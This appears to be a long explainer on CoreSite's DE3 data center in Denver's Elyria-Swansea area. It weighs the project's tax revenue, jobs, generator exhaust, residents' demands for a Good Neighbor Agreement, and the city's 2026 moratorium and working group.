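Most of the sales tax goes into the city's general budget. A small part goes to Denver Health, the public hospital system, which receives about $67 million from a 0.34% tax that voters approved in 2024, according to Govly (2026). That money pays for emergency medicine, primary care and mental health services, and helps cover care for uninsured patients. In proportion, the city's full 5.15% tax would raise about $1 billion a year, and DE3's $3 million would add about 0.3% to that.

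Neither CoreSite's documents nor the published accounts of the city's estimate include a share reserved for GES. About 10,000 of Denver's more than 700,000 residents live there. If the city spent the $8.5 million a year equally on all residents, GES would get about $120,000. It might get more, because some city services go mainly to people with low incomes, but the council could spend the money anywhere.

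Cities can negotiate for more specific benefits. Officials in St. Louis got a data center developer to pay roughly $15 million toward public Wi-Fi and other projects, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. In the same article, Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute, a research organization, said the evidence on such agreements is mixed, partly because residents struggle to hold developers to their promises.

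### What happened to the $9 million rebate?

In 2024 the economic development office negotiated a deal that would have given CoreSite half of the sales and use tax from building and setting up the campus, for 15 years or until it had received $9 million. If the $200 million estimate was right, the city would still have kept more than 95% of the revenue.

CoreSite's representative argued that building in Denver would raise its costs and its customers' prices, and that it needed the rebate to compete with other states, according to Citizen Portal. The argument had some merit, since about 37 states offered data centers tax incentives, Oldham reported. Colorado still has no statewide sales tax exemption for them, and a House committee shelved the latest bill in May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1030* (2026).

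When the council's Business, Arts, Workforce, Climate and Aviation Services Committee considered the deal, members asked why Denver should subsidize a heavy user of water and power while the city was trying to use both more efficiently. After the two postponed votes, CoreSite withdrew the request before it reached the full council, Government Technology reported. A company spokesperson said that losing the rebate would have "a meaningful impact on the project's finances" but that the first phase would go ahead.

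This is fairly good evidence that CoreSite did not need the rebate to build DE3. The rebate was worth less than 4% of the building's cost, and CoreSite had already bought the land. If the council had approved the rebate, Denver would probably have paid up to $9 million for a building it was going to get anyway.

The rebate might matter more for DE4 and DE5, since CoreSite hasn't committed to building either. The company said in 2024 that it expected city support to be "crucial to future phases". In February 2026, El Semanario reported that the GES Coalition had urged officials to refuse any public incentive for the project unless CoreSite first committed in writing to enforceable protections and community benefits. One Elyria resident quoted in the article complained that officials were "incentivizing" another polluter. He may have meant the rebate, which CoreSite had dropped more than a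 year earlier.

Douglas County, south of Denver, has since made a more generous offer. *Douglas County approves $19M tax rebate for Parker data center* (Melito, 2026) reported that commissioners unanimously approved the $19 million rebate over 35 years for a project that would create 16 jobs. That is about $1.2 million per job, compared with $120,000 for each of the 75 permanent jobs Denver expected from the full CoreSite campus. But cost per job is a harsh way to judge either deal, because the main local benefit of a data center is usually tax revenue.

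### How many jobs, and for whom?

CoreSite plans to hire about 20 long-term employees for DE3, the first of three buildings. The city's figure of 75 was for all three, so the two figures are roughly consistent.

Data centers need few workers once they open. One researcher told WYSU (2026) that they can have one worker for an area the size of a Walmart. By that standard, DE3, which is about as big as a large Walmart, could have about one worker. Data centers in Ohio had created about 22,300 short-term jobs and 4,500 permanent ones as of 2024, according to the same report.

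The question-and-answer sheet adds that each direct job in the industry supports more than six elsewhere. The fact sheet shows that this is a national figure, covering jobs "elsewhere in the U.S. economy". At that rate, 20 employees would support more than 120 other jobs, but many would be outside Denver, and some would exist without DE3.

According to CoreSite's fact sheet, the project has employed about 175 construction workers over 24 months, with as many as 250 at the peak. If 175 is the average, that comes to 350 years of full-time work, and the permanent staff would need more than 17 years to do as much.

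At the city council's May 2026 hearing on a moratorium, building trades unions argued that the data center would provide long-term work. Julian Aguilar of Local 68 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) said it could last at least ten years, which would mean "ten years of wages and benefits for our members", Denver7 reported. Sergio Cordova of Pipefitters Local 208 said maintenance, equipment upgrades and expansions would provide work long after construction and help sustain apprenticeships, according to The Gazette. The business manager of Sheet Metal Workers Local 9 responded to the wider debate in November, writing in *Skilled union workers deserve a seat at the table* that the people who build data centers "are our neighbors" (Alvino, 2026).

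Aguilar's ten-year figure is plausible for some of the work. CoreSite plans to open DE3 in three phases, and electricians and pipefitters will have to return as new customers move in and old equipment wears out. But these crews would be much smaller than the one that built DE3, unless CoreSite also builds DE4 and DE5. The unions have an interest in data centers across the region because their members can move from one project to the next.

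It is less clear how much of this work goes to GES residents. CoreSite held a job fair in July 2025 but has not published how many local residents it or its contractors hired. It tells residents that its training program helps "community members" start careers in data centers, but the fact sheet describes one that teaches employees new skills. A program for current employees won't help many neighbors get hired.

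The jobs may pay well. CoreSite reports more than $32.5 million a year in wages and bonuses for its 200-plus Denver employees, or about $160,000 each. But executives and other office staff at its Denver headquarters raise that average, so a technician at DE3 would probably earn a good deal less.

### What has the neighborhood received?

The largest local improvement with a published price is the $743,000 asbestos cleanup. The lot had been a concrete works for 70 years, according to Data Center Dynamics. Removing the asbestos reduces the risk that someone will disturb it later. But CoreSite had to deal with it to build there, as another developer would have. The cleanup is therefore a benefit compared with leaving the lot abandoned, but not necessarily compared with another new use.

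CoreSite also promises wider sidewalks, better crosswalks, 75 trees, and a public plaza with benches, picnic tables and lawns for play. The number of shrubs it promises varies, from 2,671 in the question-and-answer sheet to 3,000 in the fact sheet and "more than 30,000" on the community page. The last figure probably has an extra zero.

These improvements are useful on an industrial street, especially for families at the Vina apartments. But cities usually require large developments to include sidewalks, landscaping and drainage, so not all of the improvements are voluntary. The plaza will add less than it would elsewhere, because Elyria Park is across the street and people using the plaza will be close to the generators.

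CoreSite says upgraded fiber will bring residents faster internet and Wi-Fi. Fiber in the street could help, but an internet provider would still have to connect homes and offer a price people can afford. CoreSite doesn't say which provider would do this, what it would charge or how many homes it would connect.

The $50,000 went to community spaces, including a new game room at the Swansea Recreation Center and computer equipment for the Jack A. Vickers Boys and Girls Club, which serves more than 60 GES families. The sum is about 0.02% of what DE3 cost and equals a little over three days of its estimated property tax.

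Residents who say the gains go elsewhere are largely right about the money. The profits will go to investors, mainly Stonepeak. The tax revenue is spread across Denver, the construction wages go to workers across the region, and the online services reach users over an even wider area. Alfredo Reyes, a city council candidate who joined a walk to the site in September 2026, accused developers of taking the community's water, air and resources and "selling it back to us as progress", Bucket List Community News reported. His description leaves out the cleanup and the tax revenue, but GES bears nearly all of the generator exhaust and noise and gets only a small part of the benefits.

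### Could it push people out?

The GES Coalition places DE3 in a long history of displacement, including the widening of I-70, the National Western Center and real estate speculation. Unlike the highway, DE3 stands on an old industrial lot, and CoreSite did not demolish homes to build it. Its twenty permanent employees are also too few to affect local rents much, even if they all moved to the neighborhood.

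Any displacement would more likely happen indirectly, through higher land prices. CoreSite paid more than $2 million an acre for its land. If other companies pay similar prices, groups like the GES Coalition will find it harder to buy land for affordable housing, as community land trusts do. Most industrial land isn't available for housing, so this concern applies mainly to lots that the city might rezone.

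New sidewalks and trees can also raise rents, while noise and diesel exhaust can lower the value of nearby homes. Renters would suffer more from the first effect and homeowners from the second. Nobody has published evidence that DE3 has caused either, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the much larger redevelopment at the old stock show grounds.

Residents who fear displacement also want a say in what happens to the area. Ana Varela, an Elyria resident and coalition member, told Bucket List Community News that the neighborhood "has been rebuilt many times since its founding" and needs a voice in its infrastructure. Another activist, Alessandra Chavira, told Denver7 that the best outcome would be to shut the data center and use the building for something that benefits the community. The owners are very unlikely to agree, given the more than $250 million invested in the data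 center.

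## What have residents demanded, and what has CoreSite agreed to?

Residents want CoreSite to sign a binding contract, called a Good Neighbor Agreement, that would limit DE3's exhaust and water use, restrict what its customers can do there, and let neighbors enforce the terms. The two sides had almost certainly not signed one by early December 2026. CoreSite has published some of the figures residents asked for and promised to pay for any new substation. It has not publicly agreed to cleaner engines, air monitors, a water cap, limits on surveillance, penalties or resident oversight.

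### How did the campaign start?

Alfonso Espino, who grew up in Globeville, is a lead organizer of the GES Coalition, according to KGNU's *The community of Denver neighbors organizing against a data center*. Oldham reported that he also sits on the board of Tepeyac Community Health Center, the clinic a block from DE3.

Coalition board member Robin Reichhardt told Bucket List Community News that he had a hunch about the project's environmental impact at first but put it aside because CoreSite was building on an old concrete plant. He said he changed his mind as he read more about data centers elsewhere. The article dates the project's introduction to fall 2024, around the time of CoreSite's second community meeting.

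Colorado Public Radio brought the project to wider attention in mid-October 2025, when the building was three floors of bare steel, according to the Pagosa Daily Post's *How to View Denver's Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers*. Espino later said it took months to get CoreSite to commit to a public meeting, so the coalition was probably in talks with the company by the end of that year.

In KOAA's *Globeville Elyria-Swansea advocates worry about impacts of new data center*, an early statement of his case, he objected to the building's water and power use as much as to its exhaust, saying that "the grid has been depleted for a long time" in the area. Xcel planned its Poder substation partly to make power there more reliable, which gives his complaint some support. CoreSite's spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski replied, correctly, that the land was zoned for heavy industry and "therefore, zoned for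 data center development".

By January 2026, an ally of the coalition was citing the neighborhood in a statewide debate over tax breaks. Harmony Cummings, founder of the Greenhouse Connection Center, said in Earthjustice's *Colorado advocates new data center handout bill misses the mark* that Elyria-Swansea was "already feeling the impacts of big data center development". DE3 was still being built, so any impacts from that building would have come from its construction.

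The campaign continued through the year with a press conference before the council's May vote and neighborhood walks past the site. On October 7, a national Scripps story about data center pauses, carried by ABC 10 News San Diego, featured Espino and council member Darrell Watson.

### What did residents ask for, and how has CoreSite answered?

Residents delivered their Good Neighbor Proposal on February 13, 2026. Oldham reported that 215 people living near the site had signed it. That is about 2% of the population of Globeville, Elyria and Swansea, so the signatures don't show what most residents think, but the people nearest the generators have the most at stake.

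El Semanario (2026) published the main terms, which would apply to all three planned buildings. Residents gave CoreSite until 5 p.m. on February 24 to reply in writing and name people with the authority to negotiate. They wanted technical information and draft limits within 15 days, and a meeting to finalize the draft agreement within 30.

**Disclosure.** Residents asked CoreSite to publish a packet of information and keep it up to date, with no non-disclosure agreements. The packet would cover how fast the building's power use will grow, where its water will come from and where it will go, how CoreSite will test the generators, and what it will do in an emergency. Residents wanted actual volumes as well as percentages.

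CoreSite has met part of this demand. Its question-and-answer sheet gives the maximum power and water use for DE3 and for the full campus, and its community page gives DE3's expected average water use. Neither gives the volume of water DE3 will discharge, the noise levels of its equipment or dates for the growth in power use, and neither mentions non-disclosure agreements.

According to Oldham, the coalition also asked for an independent health equity analysis of the data center's emissions, noise, traffic, water use and emergency plans. CoreSite has not publicly agreed to pay for one. It could start by publishing the air pollution modeling from its permit application.

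**Electricity costs.** Residents want CoreSite and its tenants to pay for every grid upgrade that DE3 causes, so that other customers pay nothing for them. If the site needs a new substation, they want CoreSite to build it before the campus draws any more power.

The two sides are closest on this demand. CoreSite has promised to pay for a substation if it builds DE4 and DE5, though it hasn't said the substation would come first. A Good Neighbor Agreement could not fully settle who pays for new power plants and shared lines, because state regulators decide how Xcel divides those costs among its customers.

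Residents want generator engines that meet at least the Tier 4 Final standard, a binding cap on running hours, and no exceptions for rented or temporary generators. They also want independent monitors at the fence to measure nitrogen oxides and particles, with public results, alerts when pollution exceeds a limit, and penalties.

The state approved Tier 2 engines seven months before CoreSite received the proposal. In its public answers, CoreSite points to how rarely the engines will run but does not explicitly refuse Tier 4. Ruszkowski told Oldham that she expected the engines to run less than 50 hours a year.

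CoreSite still has some room to compromise. Eight of the 14 engines had not arrived by June, so the company could buy cleaner ones for the later phases. It could also add exhaust controls to the first six. Monitors at the fence would cost much less than new engines and would show whether the exhaust is as limited as CoreSite expects. The company has not publicly offered any of these measures.

**Water.** The proposal includes binding caps with penalties, a design that uses recycled water before drinking water where possible, and monthly public reports on the building's water use and discharge. CoreSite says it recirculates cooling water "whenever possible" but has not offered a cap.

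A yearly cap on water use slightly above CoreSite's forecast average of 115,000 gallons a day would not require the company to use less water if the forecast is right. CoreSite may hesitate to accept one because its tenants decide how heavily to use their computers, which affects how much water the cooling system needs. A much lower cap would probably require a different cooling system, which would be expensive to install in a finished building.

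**Surveillance and deportation.** Residents want CoreSite to disclose its tenants and what they use the building for. They also want enforceable ways to end contracts that support mass surveillance, "dragnet policing, deportation operations, or war/occupation decision systems". These demands matter to many people in the largely Latino neighborhood because immigration enforcement could affect their families.

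CoreSite does not address this demand in its published answers. The company says it expects to rent space to state and local government agencies, among others, but it has not named a tenant. No public evidence links DE3 to deportation or surveillance work.

CoreSite would also find such a promise hard to keep. It rents out space and power and normally can't see what its customers' computers do. It could refuse to rent to a particular agency or write a ban into its leases, but that agency might still use DE3 through a cloud company with thousands of customers. Even a ban that worked would mostly move the computing to another building. Naming direct tenants would be more practical, though some customers keep their server locations secret for security.

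**Penalties and oversight.** Residents want fines, the right to recover public benefits if CoreSite breaks its promises, and a resident-run body with access to the data. They also want CoreSite to pay for lawyers and technical experts they choose, so they could enforce the agreement if public agencies fail to act.

CoreSite has not publicly accepted or rejected any of these demands. On its question-and-answer sheet, under the question of whether it will sign, it says it has begun mediation in the hope of reaching a "mutually acceptable agreement". That wording suggests it will not sign the residents' version as written.

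### What happened on February 24?

Residents had expected CoreSite to reply to the proposal at a public meeting on February 24. Bucket List Community News reported that nearly 700 people gathered inside and outside the GeoTech Environmental Equipment building. Demonstrators carried a banner with the words "be a good neighbor" and a picture of the children's television host Mr. Rogers.

CoreSite did not attend the town hall. In a statement to The Denver Gazette, it cited "some developments over the weekend" and the safety of its team. A spokesperson said the company's leaders were concerned about social media conversations regarding the event but did not elaborate, according to Denver7's *Data center developer skips out on Denver town hall*. Espino said the coalition had learned of CoreSite's decision only that day.

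Neither news report describes a threat, so it's hard to judge how serious the danger was. A company can reasonably keep its staff away from a large, angry crowd, but CoreSite could have taken questions by video. Its absence made its claim to want a conversation with the neighborhood less credible.

Watson moderated a panel of officials from Denver Water, Xcel, the city's planning department and the state health department. They answered questions about the data center, which none of them owned. The state health officials said they did not know all the health and environmental effects of data centers, Denver7 reported.

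### Where do the talks stand?

CoreSite told The Gazette that evening that it was committed to the city's mediation process for a Good Neighbor Agreement. By mid-April, Ruszkowski had told Oldham that the mediation had begun. The residents' 30-day deadline had passed by then, and neither side had published a draft.

On its community page, CoreSite says it has been "exploring" an agreement for "the better part of 2026", in a process that its team "voluntarily initiated". The process was voluntary, since no law required the company to negotiate, but the claim that CoreSite initiated it is harder to accept because residents had delivered a detailed proposal 11 days before that first statement about mediation. CoreSite may mean that it suggested bringing in a mediator.

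The page still described the talks this way in early December 2026, but that sentence had been there since at least June. The company also wrote in its June 25 CoreSite generator notice that it was working toward an agreement. There has been no public sign of a deal since then, and both sides would have good reason to announce one, so they probably haven't signed anything. It is much less clear whether they are still meeting.

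So little is known partly because Colorado law generally keeps what people say in mediation confidential. Confidentiality can help, since CoreSite might offer cleaner engines in private before it would in public. But residents insisted in their proposal that the matter "cannot be handled in private", and the 215 people who signed it may not be able to find out what CoreSite has offered.

### Do the opponents want the same thing?

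The Good Neighbor Proposal sets conditions for running the data center, so it implicitly accepts that DE3 will open. Ana Varela, a coalition member who lives in Elyria, took a similar view in Bucket List Community News: "But it's here, so what are we going to do for the neighborhood?"

Other demands go further. At the February meeting, Espino asked why officials weren't discussing "denying building two and three outright". The coalition and its partners later ran a letter campaign, Action Network's *Ensure the Data Center Moratorium Protects the People*, that called for a ban on new large data centers in Globeville, Elyria-Swansea and other heavily burdened neighborhoods. Under the letter's proposal, new large data centers elsewhere in Denver would need a public hearing and Tier 4 engines that shut down automatically if their emissions controls fail.

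These positions are compatible, since someone can want strict rules for the existing building and a ban on the next two. Espino called the city's pause "an important first step" at the coalition's press conference in May, Government Technology reported. After the vote, he said, "The real fight is going to be about what comes after the moratorium," according to Denver7's *Denver City Council unanimously approves one-year moratorium on new data center construction*.

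Some neighbors oppose the data center altogether. Alessandra Chavira wants it closed and the building reused for the community. Jason Angelo, whose family has lived in the area for three generations, called it a "Poison Plant" in El Semanario and told politicians to take the pollution to their own neighborhoods. Mercedes Gonzalez, a longtime resident involved with the coalition, told Bucket List Community News that putting a data center in a low-income community was an injustice and showed "a lack of respect."

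An agreement would be harder for this group to accept, because companies usually want something in return, often a promise not to oppose the project. But closing DE3 would be very difficult, because the owners would probably sue if the city tried to shut it without paying them.

### What would make an agreement enforceable?

A Good Neighbor Agreement is a contract, so a court can enforce it only if its promises are clear and the right people have signed. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research and policy organization, obtained and compared ten agreements between data center developers and local governments. None was with a residents' group, so they are an imperfect guide to what the GES Coalition could get, but they show which terms are likely to work.

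The coalition's demand for outside enforcement rights matters because people who aren't parties to a contract usually can't sue over it unless the contract was meant to give them that right. If only the city and CoreSite signed, residents might have to rely on the city to enforce the terms.

It also matters which company signs an agreement. The state issued the generator permit to CoreSite Real Estate DE3, LLC, and Stonepeak expected to own most of the joint venture. A promise from the parent company alone might not bind the company that owns the building, or a later buyer. Residents would need a clause like the one in Frederick County, Maryland, where FAS found that the developer's obligations are attached to the land and apply to future owners.

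The terms also have to be specific enough to test. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, limits water use to 20,000 gallons a day, about a sixth of DE3's expected average. But its noise section has no decibel limit and allows noise complaints only once every two years. Festus, Missouri, requires Tier 4 engines if the developer uses generators, and St. Louis requires them along with batteries to reduce how often the engines run. The demand for Tier 4 engines is therefore not unusual, although those developers agreed to it at an earlier stage than CoreSite would.

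Two of the residents' demands would go beyond these agreements. None of the subjects FAS lists covers what tenants do with their computers, and FAS noted that even Lancaster's agreement, its baseline, has no community oversight body.

The consequences for breaking an agreement vary widely:

| Place | If the developer breaks the agreement | How this would work for DE3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeKalb, Illinois | It has 15 days to fix the problem, with extensions; a court can then award damages or order it to comply | A court could order CoreSite to install a promised air monitor |
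| Frederick County, Maryland | It has 60 days to fix the problem, and nonbinding arbitration must come before a lawsuit | Too slow for a generator violation that lasts one afternoon |
| St. Louis, Missouri | It makes set payments if hiring or tax revenue falls short | CoreSite could pay a set amount for each extra hour or gallon |
| El Paso, Texas | The city can end the agreement or reduce its tax grants | Denver gives DE3 no tax grant to reduce |
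| Pima County, Arizona | Courts can't order it to comply, and damages are limited | Residents could do little about a continuing violation |

Fixed payments would probably suit DE3 best, because residents could easily count the hours of exhaust but would struggle to prove how much harm one evening of it had done. The money should also be guaranteed. In Lancaster, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) backs the developer's $20 million in contributions. CoreSite could provide a smaller one to cover fines and monitoring.

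### What leverage do residents have left?

Local governments can usually get more from a developer that still needs something from them. In Festus, the developer's $40 million in community payments depends on a tax abatement. These trades can be poor deals for the public. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is due to receive $18 million for a community fund but expects to give up about $529 million in tax rebates, or $29 for every dollar it receives.

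CoreSite needs no council vote for DE3, so the coalition's best remaining leverage is over DE4 and DE5. Denver's pause blocks both buildings for now (Bhakta, 2026, *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*), and CoreSite will have to meet whatever rules the city writes next. It might accept tougher terms for DE3 in exchange for the coalition's support, or at least its silence, when it applies to build the other two. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues more generally that a pause can give communities time to work out such agreements.

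This leverage is limited, because CoreSite doesn't expect to need either building before 2030. The coalition also wants the city to ban new large data centers in the neighborhood, and a ban would give CoreSite much less reason to make concessions on the one it already has. Residents may well prefer the ban, since stopping two more buildings could matter more to them than better terms for the first.

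Bad publicity gives residents some leverage too. CoreSite wants government agencies, schools and healthcare companies as tenants, and such customers might avoid a building with angry neighbors. The city could go further and refuse to rent space in DE3 until CoreSite signs.

The state bill that failed in 2026 would have required data center developers to make community benefit agreements with neighborhoods like this one, Oldham reported. Reichhardt supported it on the coalition's behalf in Earthjustice's *Legislation Introduced to Ensure Common-Sense Guardrails on Data Centers in Colorado*. Without such a law, CoreSite can negotiate indefinitely and open DE3 without an agreement.

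## What does Denver's moratorium stop, and what comes after it?

Denver's moratorium stops city staff from accepting or processing applications for new data centers until May 21, 2027. It blocks DE4 and DE5 but does not affect DE3. A 26-member working group is due to recommend permanent rules by May 2027, and the council expects to consider them that summer, after the moratorium ends. Some of the rules could apply to DE3, but probably fewer than the neighborhood's council member has suggested.

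### How did the pause become law?

Mayor Mike Johnston announced the pause on February 23, 2026, the day before the residents' town hall. Denver7's *City of Denver announces pause on new data centers* reports that he said it would give the city time to set "clear and consistent" guardrails and that the work would probably take "several months". News From The States reported that tension over the CoreSite project had led him to call for the pause. Council member Paul Kashmann, whose office had been studying data centers for months, supported a pause but told The Gazette that "there remains distance between the mayor's view and mine".

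The council still had to pass an ordinance. A committee approved Council Bill 26-0431 on March 31, and on April 13 the full council scheduled a public hearing for May 18, according to *Colorado Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory. The council passed the bill unanimously on the night of the hearing, and it took effect three days later.

### Which applications does it freeze?

The bill covers only projects whose "proposed primary use" is a data center, according to the official summary in TLDR Gov's *City Council* (2026). A hospital that wants a server room in a new wing could still apply, because the building's main use would be medical care. The phrase could also cause disputes, for example if a company proposed an office building with several floors of servers and called the offices the primary use.

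*Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the moratorium covers zoning permits, site development plans and amendments to them. It exempts projects that already have permits and buildings used mainly for communications or telecommunications. The second exemption could arguably cover a colocation company like CoreSite, since connecting networks is a large part of what it sells. But city officials have treated CoreSite's next two buildings as data centers, so they evidently don't read the exemption that broadly.

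The pause can also end early. It lasts for a year or until Denver adopts rules for data centers, whichever comes first, Bhakta reported.

DE3 continues because it already had its permits and was well into construction. DE4 and DE5 have an approved site plan but no permits of their own. Axios reported in early March, before the committee vote, that the pause would not stop the later phases. After the bill passed, Denver7 reported that any later phases would stop.

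The moratorium has little immediate effect on CoreSite, because the company doesn't expect to build either of the buildings it halts before 2030. A spokesperson told Denver7 on the day of the vote, "This moratorium is not about CoreSite." That is roughly true of its immediate effect, but the dispute over DE3 is the main reason Denver has a moratorium.

The freeze applies only to city approvals. A developer can still buy land, negotiate with Xcel for power or apply to the state for an air permit, and be ready to file with the city when the pause ends. The GES Coalition was referring to this kind of preparation when it said the year must not become "a lobbyist waiting room", in a statement quoted in Mile High CRE's *City Council Enacts Moratorium on Data Center Development*. The coalition wanted binding protections before the next permit or utility agreement.

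### What happened at the May 18 hearing?

Nearly 60 people signed up to speak, many of them from north Denver, and the testimony lasted more than two hours. Shannon Hoffman told council members that they would never want their mothers to live next to the building. Jesus Loaiza asked them to ban data centers outright instead of passing the moratorium, saying "a pause is not enough," according to Denver7.

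Business groups disagreed. Daniel Riley of the Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation accepted that the questions about energy and water were legitimate, but said "a blanket moratorium on an entire industry is not the right tool", The Gazette reported. The Downtown Denver Partnership stayed neutral, and its representative Britt Diehl said it was reasonable to study the effects before writing rules. The building trades unions spoke in favor of the jobs.

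Responding to the claim that a pause would scare off employers, Kashmann said Denver was "no longer open for unregulated businesses" that threaten public health, according to Government Technology's *Denver City Council Approves Data Center Moratorium*. At-large member Sarah Parady went further after hearing about the health effects, saying, "I just don't see how we can even consider allowing this."

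Council President Amanda Sandoval apologized to the residents of Globeville and Elyria-Swansea because she "did not stop that data center" when the request for a $9 million tax rebate came to the council, The Gazette reported. She called it a misstep in thinking about what the mayor's administration had brought to the council.

The council couldn't have stopped DE3 by refusing the rebate, because CoreSite gave up the rebate and built anyway. But if the council had passed a moratorium in the fall of 2024, before the city approved the site plan, it could probably have held up DE3 while the city wrote rules. The 2026 bill took seven weeks to get from committee to a final vote, so the council had time to pass one before the approval.

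Flor Alvidrez disliked the plan that came with the moratorium. She said she had seen the administration use task forces "over and over again" and that the approach had never worked out. She voted for the moratorium anyway because it would at least prevent more data centers from going up in the meantime.

### Who will recommend the new rules?

The ordinance calls for a working group to study data centers and recommend policy. In May, the council planned for these 26 seats, according to Government Technology:

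| Members | Seats |
|---|---|
| Community members | 7 |
| City departments (ex officio) | 7 |
| City council | 3 |
| Advocacy groups | 3 |
| Utilities | 2 |
| Unions | 2 |
| Data center industry | 1 |
| Subject matter expert | 1 |

City officials and staff would hold ten of the 26 seats, and community members and advocates would hold another ten. If the ex officio members don't vote, the community members and advocates would have a bare majority, with ten of the other 19 seats. The industry would have one seat, though the unions and utilities may share some of its interests.

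The city took three months to begin recruiting. Applications were open from August 21 to September 4, and community members had to live in Denver. Denver7 reported that the city is spending $400,000 from its Climate Protection Fund on the process and hired two outside firms, Group 14 Engineering and Civic Consulting Collaborative, to run it. By then the planned membership also included academics and experts in health care and air quality.

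*Denver names data center advisory group amid moratorium* (Booth and Lenz, 2026) reports that the mayor and council named 26 people to the group on October 7. The appointments came about three weeks before the city's deadline, but 38% of the moratorium year had already passed. The city planned meetings and small neighborhood gatherings for the rest of 2026 and into 2027. Any meetings the group has held since October have attracted little press attention.

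The group will study water use, noise, air quality and where data centers may go, according to Rocky Mountain Voice. Its planned topics also include energy use, cooling systems and renewable energy. Johnston said the concerns he hears most often are water, electricity costs and noise. He did not mention diesel exhaust, one of the main subjects of the residents' proposal to CoreSite.

Water use may be the easiest figure to agree on. Denver Water told Bhakta that DE3 could need roughly 20 times the 4.4 million gallons a year that its average industrial customer uses. That is about right if the building runs at full load every day of the year. At the load CoreSite expects, it would still use a little under ten times that average.

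### Is the working group politicized?

Alfonso Espino of the GES Coalition told Denver7 in August that the coalition had submitted a list of names for the working group, including environmental advocates and academics who know about data centers, and that the city kept changing how it would choose members. Even with open applications, he said, the mayor's office and council members would make the selections, which made it "a very politicized working group". He also feared a "dog and pony show" that would calm people down, ignore the first building and produce recommendations nobody had to follow.

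City officials, by contrast, said a public call for working group members would ensure "equity and transparency", according to Mile High CRE's *Denver Forming Working Group Around Data Centers*. Johnston said he wanted a mix of experts and residents, and that the city shouldn't rush into a solution residents don't want.

Espino is right that elected officials control the membership, but that is normal for an advisory group, and the coalition's own list would also have meant handpicking members. An open call lets residents apply whom neither the coalition nor the mayor knows. A stronger complaint is that the published rules required community members to live in Denver but not near a data center. The city could have reserved seats for people in the most affected neighborhoods and let groups there choose who filled them. The coalition and its partners had asked for strong representation from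 such communities in the form letter they invited residents to send to the council through Action Network.

His worry about the recommendations is well founded, because only the council can turn them into law. In a press release before the vote, the coalition therefore asked for an enforceable ordinance covering civil liberties as well as air, water and utility bills (Yellow Scene Magazine, 2026).

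### Can new rules apply to DE3?

Once Denver adopts new regulations, some but not all of them will apply to the CoreSite building. Darrell Watson, who represents the neighborhood on the council, overstated this when he told Denver7 that the building "will be held accountable for any of those new regulations as well".

In Colorado, a vested right protects a landowner's approved project from some later changes in the rules. A landowner gets this right under state law when a local government approves a site-specific plan after notice and a public hearing, and it generally lasts three years. Courts can also recognize a vested right when an owner has a valid building permit and has spent heavily in reliance on it.

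Denver approved the Race Street site plan without a hearing, so CoreSite may not have the statute's protection. This probably makes no difference for DE3. The owners have a building permit and have put more than $250 million into a nearly finished building, and a court would very likely protect that investment.

It matters much more for DE4 and DE5, which have no permits and where construction hasn't started. Even if the site plan did create a vested right in March 2025, that right would expire after three years, in March 2028, well before CoreSite expects to build. The Gazette is therefore probably right in reporting that both sites would have to follow the new rules.

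Once DE3 opens, it will also have some protection as an existing use. When a city rezones land, a lawful business that doesn't fit the new zoning can normally stay, though the city can limit its expansion. Colorado also bars local governments from simply giving such a business a deadline to close. To close DE3, Denver would almost certainly have to pay for it, and $250 million is about 30 years of the taxes the building might bring in.

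None of this exempts an owner from rules that apply to all property, such as fire and electrical codes. Rules written only for data centers are harder to judge. CoreSite could argue that these are land use rules that came too late to apply to its building. The city could answer that it was regulating how the building operates, not whether it may exist. A court would probably give considerable weight to how much the rule cost CoreSite and how far it interfered with the business.

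| Possible rule | Would it bind DE3? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter noise limits for all properties | Very likely | The limits would be general and control a continuing effect on neighbors |
| Regular reports on energy and water use | Likely | Reporting is cheap and doesn't restrict the use |
| Limits on when generators may be tested | Probably | CoreSite could still test and use them |
| Replacing installed engines or the cooling system | Doubtful | CoreSite would have to replace expensive equipment that regulators had allowed |
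| Minimum distance from homes | Almost certainly not | The finished building can't move |
| A ban on data centers | Almost certainly not | Denver would have to compensate the owners |

Denver already requires the owners of most large buildings, of any age, to report their energy use every year, which is a useful precedent for data center reporting. The Federation of American Scientists has recommended that Colorado require existing and new data centers that use 10 MW or more to report their monthly electricity use, their on-site generation, and the water they use and discharge. Nebraska passed similar requirements in April 2026. At half load, DE3 would draw about 11 MW, just above the 10 MW threshold, and it would fall below the threshold while only its first phase was open. Denver could set a lower one.

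Generator testing is more complicated because the state has already issued a permit for the engines. Colorado generally lets cities adopt air pollution rules stricter than its own, so Denver could probably ban testing on days with high ozone or require a day's notice to the clinic and the apartments. The city would have more trouble ordering CoreSite to replace the six Tier 2 engines it had installed by June 2026. Regulating the other eight would be easier if they had not been installed when a rule took effect, but CoreSite may well install them before the council votes on one.

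Espino wants the working group to take up these questions. He told Denver7 that its members "could very much start from here" and recommend ways to deal with the existing building. The vested rights law doesn't prevent that. The rules most likely to survive a challenge would address what neighbors notice, such as nighttime noise and exhaust during tests.

### What could happen in 2027?

The timetable makes an extension fairly likely. The working group is to meet through the spring and finish its recommendations by May 2027, and the council would consider a package of policies that summer, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026). The moratorium ends on May 21, so unless the council acts sooner than planned or extends the moratorium, companies could file applications under the old rules in the meantime. The mayor's office and the bill's sponsors have agreed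 that the deadline should move if necessary, Mile High CRE reported. Johnston said it was "very possible" to have rules in place before 2028.

A longer pause would carry some legal risk. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but it said that pauses of more than a year may deserve special skepticism. Denver could defend a few extra months much more easily if the working group had finished and the council was debating a bill.

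Denver elects its mayor and council in April 2027, and the winners take office in July, so a different council could decide on the recommendations. Kashmann can't run again because of term limits.

Denver seems most likely to restrict data centers. Johnston has asked how many the city wants, "and where, and what kind", which suggests limits on location and size more than a complete ban. Chris Hinds told the council that about half of the city's existing data center space is in the central district he represents. The land where large new ones are allowed, however, is mostly industrial and close to neighborhoods like Elyria-Swansea. Rules that keep new data centers away from homes would help those neighborhoods, but could also rule out most of the sites that developers want.

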